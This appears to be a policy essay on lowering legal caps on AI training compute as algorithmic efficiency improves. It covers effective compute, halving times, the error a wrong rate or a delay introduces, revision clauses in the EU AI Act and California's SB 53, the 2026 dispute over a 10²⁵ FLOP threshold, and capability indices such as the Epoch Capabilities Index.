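# Measuring algorithmic efficiency to adjust a cap on AI training compute

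## Background: why a fixed compute cap loosens over time

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers perform to train an AI model. Models have generally become more capable as developers have used more of it, so several proposals for restraining AI development rely on a compute cap, a legal limit on training compute. But researchers keep finding better algorithms and better training data, so developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability. A fixed cap therefore allows increasingly capable models over time.

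Some proposals would therefore lower the cap as methods improve. This requires an accurate and timely estimate of how fast they are improving, and the governments and companies bound by the cap have to trust it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the range of current published estimates at 3× to 60× a year.

### Counting training compute

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. It is easily confused with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip can perform each second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second,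 which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at that speed. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 10,000 of these chips a year, and longer in practice, because real chips do not sustain their top speed.

An engineer can calculate a training run's total compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time, or by working from the model's design and the amount of training data. The second method can be used before training begins.

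Most of the computation has traditionally gone into pre-training, the long run in which a model learns from a very large and varied body of data. Post-training is everything the developer does to the model after that. It includes the reinforcement learning that teaches the model to write code, solve science problems and behave as an assistant (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Inference compute is what the finished model uses to answer a request, and a model can often do better on a hard problem by using more of it.

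Regulators and researchers disagree about which compute to count. The EU's AI Act counts all compute used to enhance the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argued in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and that developers repeat it too often for anyone to keep re-measuring. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares the EU, US and UK regimes and finds that none of them attaches obligations to inference.

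### Why regulators use it

The case for regulating by compute starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's loss (roughly, its error in predicting data it has not seen) falls as training compute rises. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to have greater potential for harm. All of these relationships are imprecise, and even Heim and Koessler, who favour compute as a regulatory measure, call it "a very crude proxy for risk".

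The reasons for capping compute are mostly practical. Frontier training runs cost millions of dollars, so developers plan them carefully and know roughly how much compute they will use before they start. Capabilities can't be tested until there is a model to test. That delay may be tolerable for a rule that only requires developers to report, but a rule that forbids a training run has to use a measure that the developer and the regulator can both know in advance.

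In principle, outsiders can also check how much compute a training run used. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm how many ran and for how long without seeing the model's architecture or data. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that all the existing rules it surveys, including the EU's and the former US order, rely on figures developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

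Large training runs are also expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million in rented chips and 10²⁵ about $7 million, so a high cap doesn't affect universities and small companies. Compute is fairly hard to game, too. A developer can tune a model to score well or badly on a particular benchmark, but cutting training compute makes the model weaker if the algorithms stay the same. That assumption is reasonable over a few months, but not over the years that a cap has to last.

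### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses a graph to explain the problem. The horizontal axis shows training compute, with each step to the right multiplying it by ten, and the vertical axis shows capability. Models of several sizes that a developer trains by the same methods fall along a rising line. When the developer adopts a better method, such as a way of filtering poor text out of the training data, the whole line moves to the left, so every level of capability takes less compute.

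Algorithmic efficiency means how little training compute is needed to reach a given capability, and the efficiency gain is how much that amount has fallen. The name is slightly misleading, since the gain comes from better data as well as better algorithms, and the essay's author suspects that data accounts for most of it. The distinction hardly matters for a cap, because a model that needs less compute to train poses the same problem whether the reduction came from cleaner data or a new architecture.

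Read the same graph vertically and it gives a second result: a developer who keeps to the old compute budget now gets a more capable model. It is as if the budget had grown. Researchers express this as effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference date

Suppose that training a model with a certain capability took 10²⁶ FLOP on the reference date, and that training methods have since become ten times as efficient. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP now has an effective compute of 10²⁵ × 10 = 10²⁶ FLOP, so it produces a model as capable as the larger run did then. A legal cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, set on the reference date to prevent developers from reaching that capability, would no longer do so, even if every developer complied.

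The graph shows the old and new lines as parallel, which would mean that a method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. But there is evidence that some gains grow with scale.

### Growth rates and halving times

Researchers report the speed of improvement in two ways. The efficiency growth rate, written g here, is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls in a year: at 10× a year, a developer needs one tenth as much twelve months later. The halving time is how long it takes for the requirement to fall by half. After t years the requirement has fallen by a factor of g to the power t, so it has halved when that factor equals 2. Solving for t and converting to months gives

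halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. To go the other way, raise 2 to the power of 12 divided by the halving time in months. The Institute for Law & AI's article, for example, cites research in which better algorithms were worth a doubling of the compute budget every nine months, which comes to about 2.5× a year.

| Efficiency growth rate | Halving time | Time until a fixed cap admits what once took 10 times the compute | What a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP admits after two years, in effective compute |
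|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 7.6 months | 25 months | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10× a year | 3.6 months | 12 months | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 60× a year | 2.0 months | 6.7 months | 3.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

These three rates span the range that Barnett reports. The difference between a halving time of two months and one of seven becomes large as it compounds. After two years, the slowest rate has loosened the cap by a factor of 9 and the fastest by a factor of 3,600. These figures assume steady improvement, but new methods arrive irregularly, so a halving time is best read as an average.

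### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

"How fast is efficiency improving?" can mean two different things, and much confusion in the published numbers comes from mixing them.

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. An observer can measure it fairly directly by recording when a model first reached a certain score and how much compute it took, then looking for later models that match the score with less. Frontier progress is the improvement that better algorithms bring to the most capable models at a given compute budget. It is harder to measure because it requires comparison with a model trained on today's budget with older methods, and such a model usually does not exist.

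Catch-up is probably the faster of the two, because developers who follow know that the goal is achievable and often know roughly how the leader achieved it. They can also use distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Epoch AI essay gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT that kept 97% of the original's capabilities for about 3% of the compute. Distillation requires a stronger model to exist already, so it reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability but does much less to produce a new one.

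Which rate a regulator needs therefore depends on the purpose of the cap. Suppose a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon already exists and took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and the government caps training at 10²⁵ FLOP to stop anyone else from building an equivalent. The regulator then needs the rate of catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match that model falls. If it falls 10× a year, the cap works for one year. The estimate should include every shortcut, including distillation, because a developer trying to match the model will use whatever works.

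A government might instead want to prevent capabilities that no model yet has. If everybody keeps to the cap, the best new model can improve only as fast as better methods increase the capability developers can get from the permitted compute, which is frontier progress. Distillation adds little here unless stronger models from before the cap are still available to learn from. They may well be, since a government is unlikely to impose a cap until a worrying model has appeared. If catch-up is indeed faster than frontier progress, a regulator who used the catch-up rate for this purpose would tighten the cap more than necessary. Using the frontier rate to restrict a capability that already exists would leave the cap too loose.

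### Caps, thresholds and the present law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which duties such as reporting or testing apply. A developer may exceed a threshold and continue training, whereas a cap prohibits any training run that would exceed it.

The existing laws described here contain compute thresholds that trigger duties for developers, but none forbids a training run because of its size. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 imposed reporting duties above 10²⁶ operations until President Trump revoked it. Congress had passed no comprehensive framework by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's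 *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. California's law, SB 53, covers models above 10²⁶ FLOP. As GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes it, companies design and disclose their own risk practices and public bodies check their claims.

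California may go further, since recommendations the state published on 18 November 2026 include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are only recommendations, and the announcement does not express the limit in compute. Compute caps exist only in proposals, mostly for international agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four proposals that would prohibit training above a set amount of compute, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

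Better algorithms weaken both thresholds and caps. An outdated threshold lets some capable models escape scrutiny, while an outdated cap lets developers lawfully train the models it was meant to prevent. There are also arguments for raising a threshold over time. Heim and Koessler point out that as computing gets cheaper, more small developers fall within its scope, and that some covered models may prove harmless. Regulators can lower a cap, but this helps only up to a point. Barnett warns that dangerous models would eventually need so little compute that developers could train them on small, unmonitored clusters, and in the extreme on a single consumer chip.

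Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that algorithmic progress is already loosening fixed compute limits. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some of them considerably less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reports that he credited much of the recent improvement to algorithms, and that since June the company has recommended lowering the regulatory threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the training total includes post-training. Another user replied there that the largest Claude models may still exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of that year's Claude models would therefore have avoided any duties triggered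 at 10²⁶ FLOP, and a cap at that level would have permitted them.

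## Writing the adjustment rule and working out the accuracy it needs

In a March 2023 article for TIME magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction, called for a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. He wanted governments to lower the cap over the following years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms, but he did not give a starting number or a rate of reduction. Later proposals have starting numbers, and most include a procedure for revising them, but none of those described here has a formula for calculating the next number.

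### Proposals for a cap that can move

Later in 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty for a global cap. It would ban AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop and regulate those that take more than 10²¹. Its members would meet to review the ban threshold one year after the treaty took effect, and would meet at least once a year after that. The reason Miotti and Wasil give in the text is that dangerous AI will take less computing over time because of algorithmic progress and other improvements, such as new prompting techniques. An international agency would eventually take over adjusting both thresholds. It could also lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that the agency itself could build human-level AI safely. The members and the agency would decide on these changes by judgement.

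A more recent draft agreement would halt the development of superintelligence until developers can do it safely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team explains the thresholds in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to declare the run, get approval and accept monitoring. The thresholds "can be modified as needed", with no set interval or formula.

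The institute relies less on revising the cap than Miotti and Wasil do, because its agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms. Monitors would check that each approved run used only algorithms from before the agreement. If that worked, efficiency would stop growing and the cap could stay the same. The team describes this as a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement starts, and that nobody doing illicit research afterwards finds a way to do it with 10²² FLOP, the level below which there is no monitoring.

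Restrictions on research can't slow algorithmic progress before the agreement takes effect, which the team expects to take one to two years. The team set its cap a little below the compute used to train some near-frontier models, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which leaves a fourfold margin. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year, an older estimate that the team cites, the margin is gone in 15 months. The team adds that recent data suggest a much faster trend, and at 10× a year the margin would last only seven months. A cap that looks strict when drafted could therefore permit training a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 by the time it takes effect.

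*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes regulating how companies divide their compute, without limiting the total. In one of its options, an AI company would have to spend perhaps 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results it publishes, with limited exceptions. That leaves 5% for everything else, including training more capable models. The government would adjust the required shares in response to measured capability, using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

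With this approach, the regulator needs to know only that a model improved faster than intended, not whether the cause was better algorithms, better data or more chips. The drawback is that the regulator responds after the improvement, when somebody has already trained the model. Lifland and his co-authors don't specify how far the shares should move for a given rise in the index, so the regulator has to judge that too, although the judgement is about a published measurement.

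### Revision clauses in existing law

Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold when necessary. The Commission would do so by a delegated act, which requires no new legislation and takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The article lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could justify a change. Lennart Heim's *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (April 2024) argues that hardware efficiency doesn't belong on this list. More efficient chips make each operation cheaper, but only better algorithms change what a developer can achieve with a given number of operations.

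California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions, including the 10²⁶ FLOP figure that defines a frontier model. The legislature then decides whether to act on the recommendation.

Neither law gives a formula for adjusting its threshold or aims at a fixed level of capability. The Commission has to make its thresholds "reflect the state of the art", and California's department has to keep the definition focused on frontier models. If the largest training runs keep growing, a threshold that follows them could rise even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it. That may suit a law meant to monitor the leading companies, but a cap meant to keep a particular capability out of reach has to fall as the compute needed for that capability falls.

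There is a case for lowering the cap more slowly, though it is weaker than for thresholds that trigger further scrutiny. Heim, writing about those thresholds, argues that the growth of algorithmic efficiency only sets an upper limit on how fast they should fall. A threshold could stay where it is, or even rise, if society gets better at defending itself or if experiments show that models of a certain capability are less dangerous than people feared. Waiting to lower such a threshold lets some models escape a check, but relaxing a cap lets developers build the very models it was supposed to prevent. A regulator could reasonably ask for evidence of better defences before making the reduction any smaller.

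### The dispute over 10²⁵ FLOP

The argument about where to set the threshold became public in late 2026. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published that June, Anthropic (2026) had asked governments to place safety duties on any company that develops models taking more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and that either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The duties include testing for catastrophic risks, hiring an independent evaluator and reporting incidents, but the threshold would not cap the compute a company could use for training.

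A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may need less compute in future, and suggests that governments might then add a threshold based on capability. It has no schedule for lowering the FLOP figure, but the $500 million would be adjusted for inflation. That adjustment is easy because statistical agencies already publish a price index that most people trust, but nobody publishes a comparable index for algorithmic efficiency.

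In October a draft bill based on the framework reached the press. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, as calling the draft a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language and saying that the company had shared it with a small number of congressional offices. The draft gave the government a narrow power to stop a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a release only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

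David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the draft on X on 17 October in a post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He allowed that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but wrote that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November, he put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, about 100 times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He argued that rules written for the most advanced systems would then also apply to smaller firms, which could absorb the cost less easily than well-funded laboratories.

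The framework's revenue and spending conditions would partly address this if the bill keeps them, because a startup would stay exempt until it met one of them. But the word "eventually" is fair, because a run of 10²⁵ FLOP gets cheaper as hardware improves, and more companies can afford one each year. Nearly every large software company might eventually meet the compute condition, leaving only the financial conditions to separate frontier developers from the rest.

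Sacks was comparing the threshold with the largest training runs. McCandlish's statement of 4 December, that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, is about how much compute a frontier capability needs. It is compatible with Sacks's figure if a few models take 10²⁷ FLOP and others do nearly as well with a tenth of that or less. McCandlish is not neutral, since his company wants the lower threshold, but he was also conceding that most of its models fall below California's threshold. His statement is good evidence that a 10²⁶ threshold now misses frontier models, but weaker evidence for a threshold of 10²⁵, because "less than 10²⁶" could mean just under.

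The two sides are arguing over a single tenfold reduction, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵. If efficiency grows 10× a year, a cap that holds capability constant must fall by that much every year. A legislature seems unlikely to repeat this argument annually, which is the main practical reason for agreeing on a formula once.

### The simplest rule

To keep a cap at the same level of capability, the regulator divides it by the efficiency gain since the reference date:

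cap(t) = cap(0) / E(t)

Here cap(0) is the cap on the reference date, t is the number of years since then, and E(t) is the efficiency gain over that time, so E(0) = 1. If efficiency grows at a steady rate g, then

E(t) = g^t

If algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year, a cap that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP falls to 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP after six months, 10²⁴ after a year and 10²³ after two. If it improves 3× a year, the cap is still 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years.

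The formula assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute in runs of every size, which may not be true. It also doesn't determine where the cap should start. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do the work of an AI researcher. If the first cap is ten times too high, later caps will be too, even if the index is perfectly accurate.

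Indexing also lowers the cap towards amounts of compute that are hard to police. If the cap started at the institute's figure of 10²⁴ FLOP and fell 10× a year, it would reach 10²² in two years. By the institute's figures, sixteen of NVIDIA's H100 chips would take two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so they could perform 10²² in about a week. The institute doubts that monitors could reliably detect a cluster of that size.

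Multiplying both sides of the rule by E(t) shows what it amounts to. A training run is legal if

training compute × E(t) ≤ cap(0)

and the left-hand side is effective compute. An indexed cap on training compute is therefore the same thing as a fixed cap on effective compute. This matters because Heim advised regulators in 2024 not to use effective compute for the time being, and to review ordinary compute thresholds regularly instead.

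Some of his objections concern timing and secrecy. A developer can work out its training compute before a run begins, but it can establish its effective compute only by testing the finished model, and an outsider might need proprietary information to check the result. Publishing the figure could also reveal how far a company's algorithms have advanced and intensify competition. A regulator can avoid much of this by calculating one E(t) for the whole industry and announcing the resulting cap in advance, so that developers have a plain number of FLOP to stay under. However, a company whose private methods are three times as efficient as the official figure implies could then train with three times the effective compute the regulator intended to allow.

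Other objections apply fully to an indexed cap. Somebody has to choose the measure of performance that defines "the same capability". Test loss is precise but is a poor guide to what a model can do in practice, and more practical tests are affected by abilities that emerge unpredictably. The result also depends on when the model is tested, because it can be improved after training. Heim estimated that such improvements are equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, though they require very little computation. Research on efficiency was also sparse, and its estimates varied widely. He thought further work might produce a standard measure, perhaps from a fixed basket of benchmarks, that could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. Until then, he thought effective compute was better suited to companies' internal use, for example to decide when a model in training is due for a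 safety review.

### What a wrong rate costs

A legislature could avoid continual measurement by writing an assumed rate into the law, so that the cap falls on a schedule everyone knows in advance. Call the assumed rate a and the true rate g. After t years the cap in force is cap(0) / a^t, while the cap that would hold capability constant is cap(0) / g^t. Dividing the first by the second gives the factor by which the cap is too loose:

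rate error = (g / a)^t

Suppose legislators assume that algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year, but it actually grows 20×. The error compounds at 20/3, or 6.7×, a year, so the cap is too loose by 2.6× after six months, 6.7× after one year and 44× after two. A cap that started at 10²⁵ FLOP would stand at 3.3 × 10²⁴ after a year, when it should have been 5 × 10²³. A developer who trained up to that cap would have an effective compute of 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although the legislature had meant to allow 10²⁵.

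The same formula applies when the law overestimates efficiency gains. If the law assumes a gain of 20× per year and the true gain is 3×, then after a year the cap is 6.7 times tighter than the legislature intended and blocks training runs it was not meant to block.

A fixed cap assumes a rate of 1×, meaning no progress. If the true rate is 20×, a fixed cap is too loose by 20× after a year, while a law that assumes 3× is too loose by 6.7×. Even a very poor estimate therefore improves on a fixed cap, as long as it errs on the low side, but its error compounds until someone corrects it.

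### What a delay costs

Now suppose that the regulator measures efficiency perfectly, but that each result takes L years to reach the cap. The cap in force reflects the efficiency gain as it stood L years ago, so it equals cap(0) / g^(t − L). Dividing by the correct cap, as before, gives

delay error = g^L

If efficiency improves at a steady rate, a constant delay leaves the cap too loose by the same factor, however long ago the reference date was. If the rate changes, the error is the efficiency gain during the delay, E(t) / E(t − L), so the same delay causes a larger error when progress is faster.

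| Efficiency growth rate | Error from a 1-month delay | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | Delay that costs a factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 1.1× | 1.3× | 1.7× | 3× | 7.6 months |
| 10× a year | 1.2× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 10× | 3.6 months |
| 20× a year | 1.3× | 2.1× | 4.5× | 20× | 2.8 months |
| 100× a year | 1.5× | 3.2× | 10× | 100× | 1.8 months |

The last column gives the halving time, ln 2 / ln g years, found by setting g^L equal to 2 and solving for L. A cap that lags by one halving time is twice as high as it should be, and a cap that lags by two is four times as high. A regulator can therefore use the halving time to work out how much delay is acceptable.

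Periodic reviews add to the delay. If the regulator revises the cap every R years, the error is g^L just after a revision and grows to g^(L + R) just before the next. Miotti and Wasil's conference, Anthropic's proposed review and California's recommendations all follow a yearly cycle. With a six-month delay and a yearly revision, the error would range from 1.7× to 5.2× if efficiency grows 3× a year, and from 3.2× to 32× if it grows 10× a year. At the faster rate, a cap revised yearly would be largely ineffective for much of the year.

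The regulator can recover most of this by combining measurement with an assumed rate. It uses the measured gain up to the date of the last measurement and keeps lowering the cap at the assumed rate from there:

cap(t) = cap(0) / (E(t − L) × a^L)

The error is now (g / a)^L, because the error in the assumed rate compounds only over the delay. The projection is therefore very useful over a few months even when the assumed rate is half the true one. If the true rate is 10×, the assumed rate is 5× and the delay is six months, the cap is too loose by 1.4×, compared with 3.2× under a rule without the projection. If the regulator also goes a year between measurements but keeps lowering the cap every month, the error peaks at 2.8× instead of 32×.

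### How accurate the estimate has to be

The accuracy the rule needs depends on how much error the cap can tolerate. According to Heim, a new generation of models generally needs about ten times the training compute of the last one to be meaningfully better. A cap that is ten times too loose therefore allows roughly one generation more than it should. An error of a factor of two is about a third of a generation, since two is about ten to the power of 0.3. A limit of two is arbitrary, but it would keep the cap close to its purpose, and a regulator might be able to meet it.

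For the adjustment to stay within a factor of two of the correct value for s years without a fresh measurement, the assumed annual rate must be within a factor of 2^(1/s) of the true rate. That factor is 1.4 for two years, 2 for one year, and 4 for six months. A regulator that can update its estimate more often can therefore use a less accurate one.

Published estimates of the rate run from 3× to 60× a year. A regulator with no other information might choose the middle of that range in proportional terms, about 13×. If the true rate is within the range, 13× is at most 4.5 times too high or too low, and a cap that falls at 13× a year stays within a factor of two of the correct level for about five and a half months. A rule of this kind is therefore feasible even with today's uncertainty, provided that each correction comes within that time of the last measurement.

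Measurement errors multiply with the other errors. If the measured gain is too low by a factor of 1.5, only 2 / 1.5, or 1.33×, remains for the other errors. With the same uncertainty about the rate, the five and a half months shrink to a little over two.

The law should also define E(t) as the total gain since the reference date and have the regulator measure it as directly as possible. If the regulator instead multiplies yearly estimates together, small errors in the same direction compound. Three successive estimates that are each 20% too low leave the total at about half its true value, which uses up the whole allowance.

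All of these margins shrink if progress speeds up. Suppose the law assumes progress of 10× a year, which is correct at first, but AI systems then accelerate the research until the true rate is 100× a year. The cap would be too loose by a factor of two after 3.6 months. With a yearly review and no other check, it would be too loose by a factor of ten before anyone had to review it.

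## Choosing a capability measure and counting the compute behind each model

To lower a cap by formula, a regulator needs E(t), the efficiency gain since the reference date. An analyst can estimate it by choosing a capability level and dividing the least training compute that reached it on the reference date by the least that reaches it now. The analyst can easily get this estimate wrong by comparing two models that are not equally capable or by miscounting the compute that went into either of them.

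### Loss, single benchmarks and indices

Loss on unseen text (validation loss) is the most precise measure, because even small differences in it are meaningful. But companies rarely publish it for their best models, and two figures are comparable only if both models predicted the same text. Loss also misses much of what post-training adds. In a 2025 essay on compute rules, Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1-high, which OpenAI probably made from GPT-4o by adding a small amount of reinforcement learning and letting the model reason for longer before answering. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. An efficiency estimate based on loss would leave out most of an improvement like that.

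A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, is closer to what a regulator cares about. A government worried about biological weapons can choose one that tests laboratory biology. But each benchmark covers a limited range of difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while o1 and o3 would both come close to full marks on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. Most recent benchmarks saturate (the best models get nearly everything right) within one or two years, and a cap may have to last longer.

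A capability index covers a wider range by combining many benchmarks. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a company that tests models independently, is a weighted average whose weights are a matter of judgement. Version 5 gives 15% to AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, and 10% to Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test. Some scores must be converted before they can be averaged. AA-Briefcase uses Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, and Raschka turns these into a fraction by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Different constants would change how much a good result on that test adds to the index. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no fixed weights, because a statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is.

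### How the threshold changes the answer

Even with a single well-understood benchmark, the estimate depends on which score the analyst treats as "the capability". The clearest demonstration comes from image classification. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) fitted a statistical model to the results of more than a hundred systems on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and estimated how quickly the compute needed for several levels of accuracy had fallen. The last column below converts the paper's halving times into yearly rates.

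| Accuracy on ImageNet | Halving time | Efficiency growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 2.9× a year |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 3.0× a year |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 3.5× a year |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 4.7× a year |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000× a year |

The last row is not credible. The best systems of the time reached only about 87% without extra training data. Older methods might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach 88%, so the calculation attributes nearly all of the achievement to better algorithms. A low threshold has the opposite effect, making algorithms look less important. AlexNet, the system that started the deep learning boom in 2012, scored about 63%, and other early methods could match it with a little more compute. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had earlier used AlexNet's performance as their threshold and found a halving time of 16 months. Erdil and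 Besiroglu estimated nine months using all their data together, with a 95% confidence interval of four to 25 months.

Between 60% and 84% accuracy, the estimates are fairly close together. A regulator could therefore measure at several thresholds, ignore any that only one or two models have reached, and publish the spread. But a government will probably impose a cap in response to the newest and most capable models, so for the first few months the threshold it cares about most will be at the top of the range, where the estimates are least reliable.

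Rounding can matter too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 49.9 on the Artificial Analysis index, which the company's website rounded to 50. An analyst looking for the model trained with the least compute among those scoring 50 or more would consider Claude 3.7 Sonnet only if they used the rounded score.

### How the ECI works

For each model and each benchmark, the ECI assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as the model's ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C. The slope, α, controls how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. It equals one half when x is zero, so a model whose capability matches the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

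Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. For a model with an ECI of 150, C − D is 4.6, so the expected score is σ(0.08 × 4.6), or 59%, on WeirdML and σ(0.21 × 4.6), or 72%, on ARC-AGI. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near 145 very well, but is almost useless for comparing two models above 180, since both would score over 99%.

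Epoch has only the scores, so it must estimate every C, D and α together. Suppose an old model took tests X and Y, and a new model took Y and Z. Their results on Y show roughly how far apart the two models are, and the new model's result on Z then shows how hard Z is. With enough overlaps, the method can place a 2023 model and a 2026 model on one scale even if they never took the same test. Ho and colleagues, who introduced the method, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

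The fit uses no information about release dates or training compute, so an analyst can use the index to measure efficiency without assuming in advance how much compute a capability takes.

The scale is arbitrary, since adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues estimated that doubling the compute, with the same training methods, raises capability by about 0.12 units on their original scale. GPT-5 is 0.7 to 0.8 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on that scale, depending on the Claude release, and 20 points above it on the published one. Doubling the compute therefore raises ECI by roughly three points, or by two to four allowing for differences among the model families in the study. An error of three points in a model's ECI would correspond to a factor of two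 in compute, which is the largest error the cap can tolerate.

### Skills that a single number misses

The ECI describes each model with one number, but models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues checked how well the number predicts individual benchmark scores. For benchmarks with more than 25 results, it accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores. The prediction errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

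Relying on a general capability index is a serious problem for a cap that targets one dangerous skill. A developer could train a small model mainly on biology, and its general score might hardly reflect its skill in that field. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may receive low scores despite being very capable in their own field. It publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and a regulator could commission one for biology. A narrower index uses fewer tests, however, so its estimates are noisier.

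The choice of benchmarks also affects the general index. Because the method uses average scores instead of results on individual questions, splitting one benchmark into two would double its influence without adding any information. Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks, because few models do well on them at first and the fit has little data. When better models supply more data, estimates for older models can shift as well. A regulator might therefore find that last year's reference capability has moved by a point or two even though nobody has retested any models.

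### The November 2026 revision

On 4 November 2026, Epoch moved the ECI to a Bayesian method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the change gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

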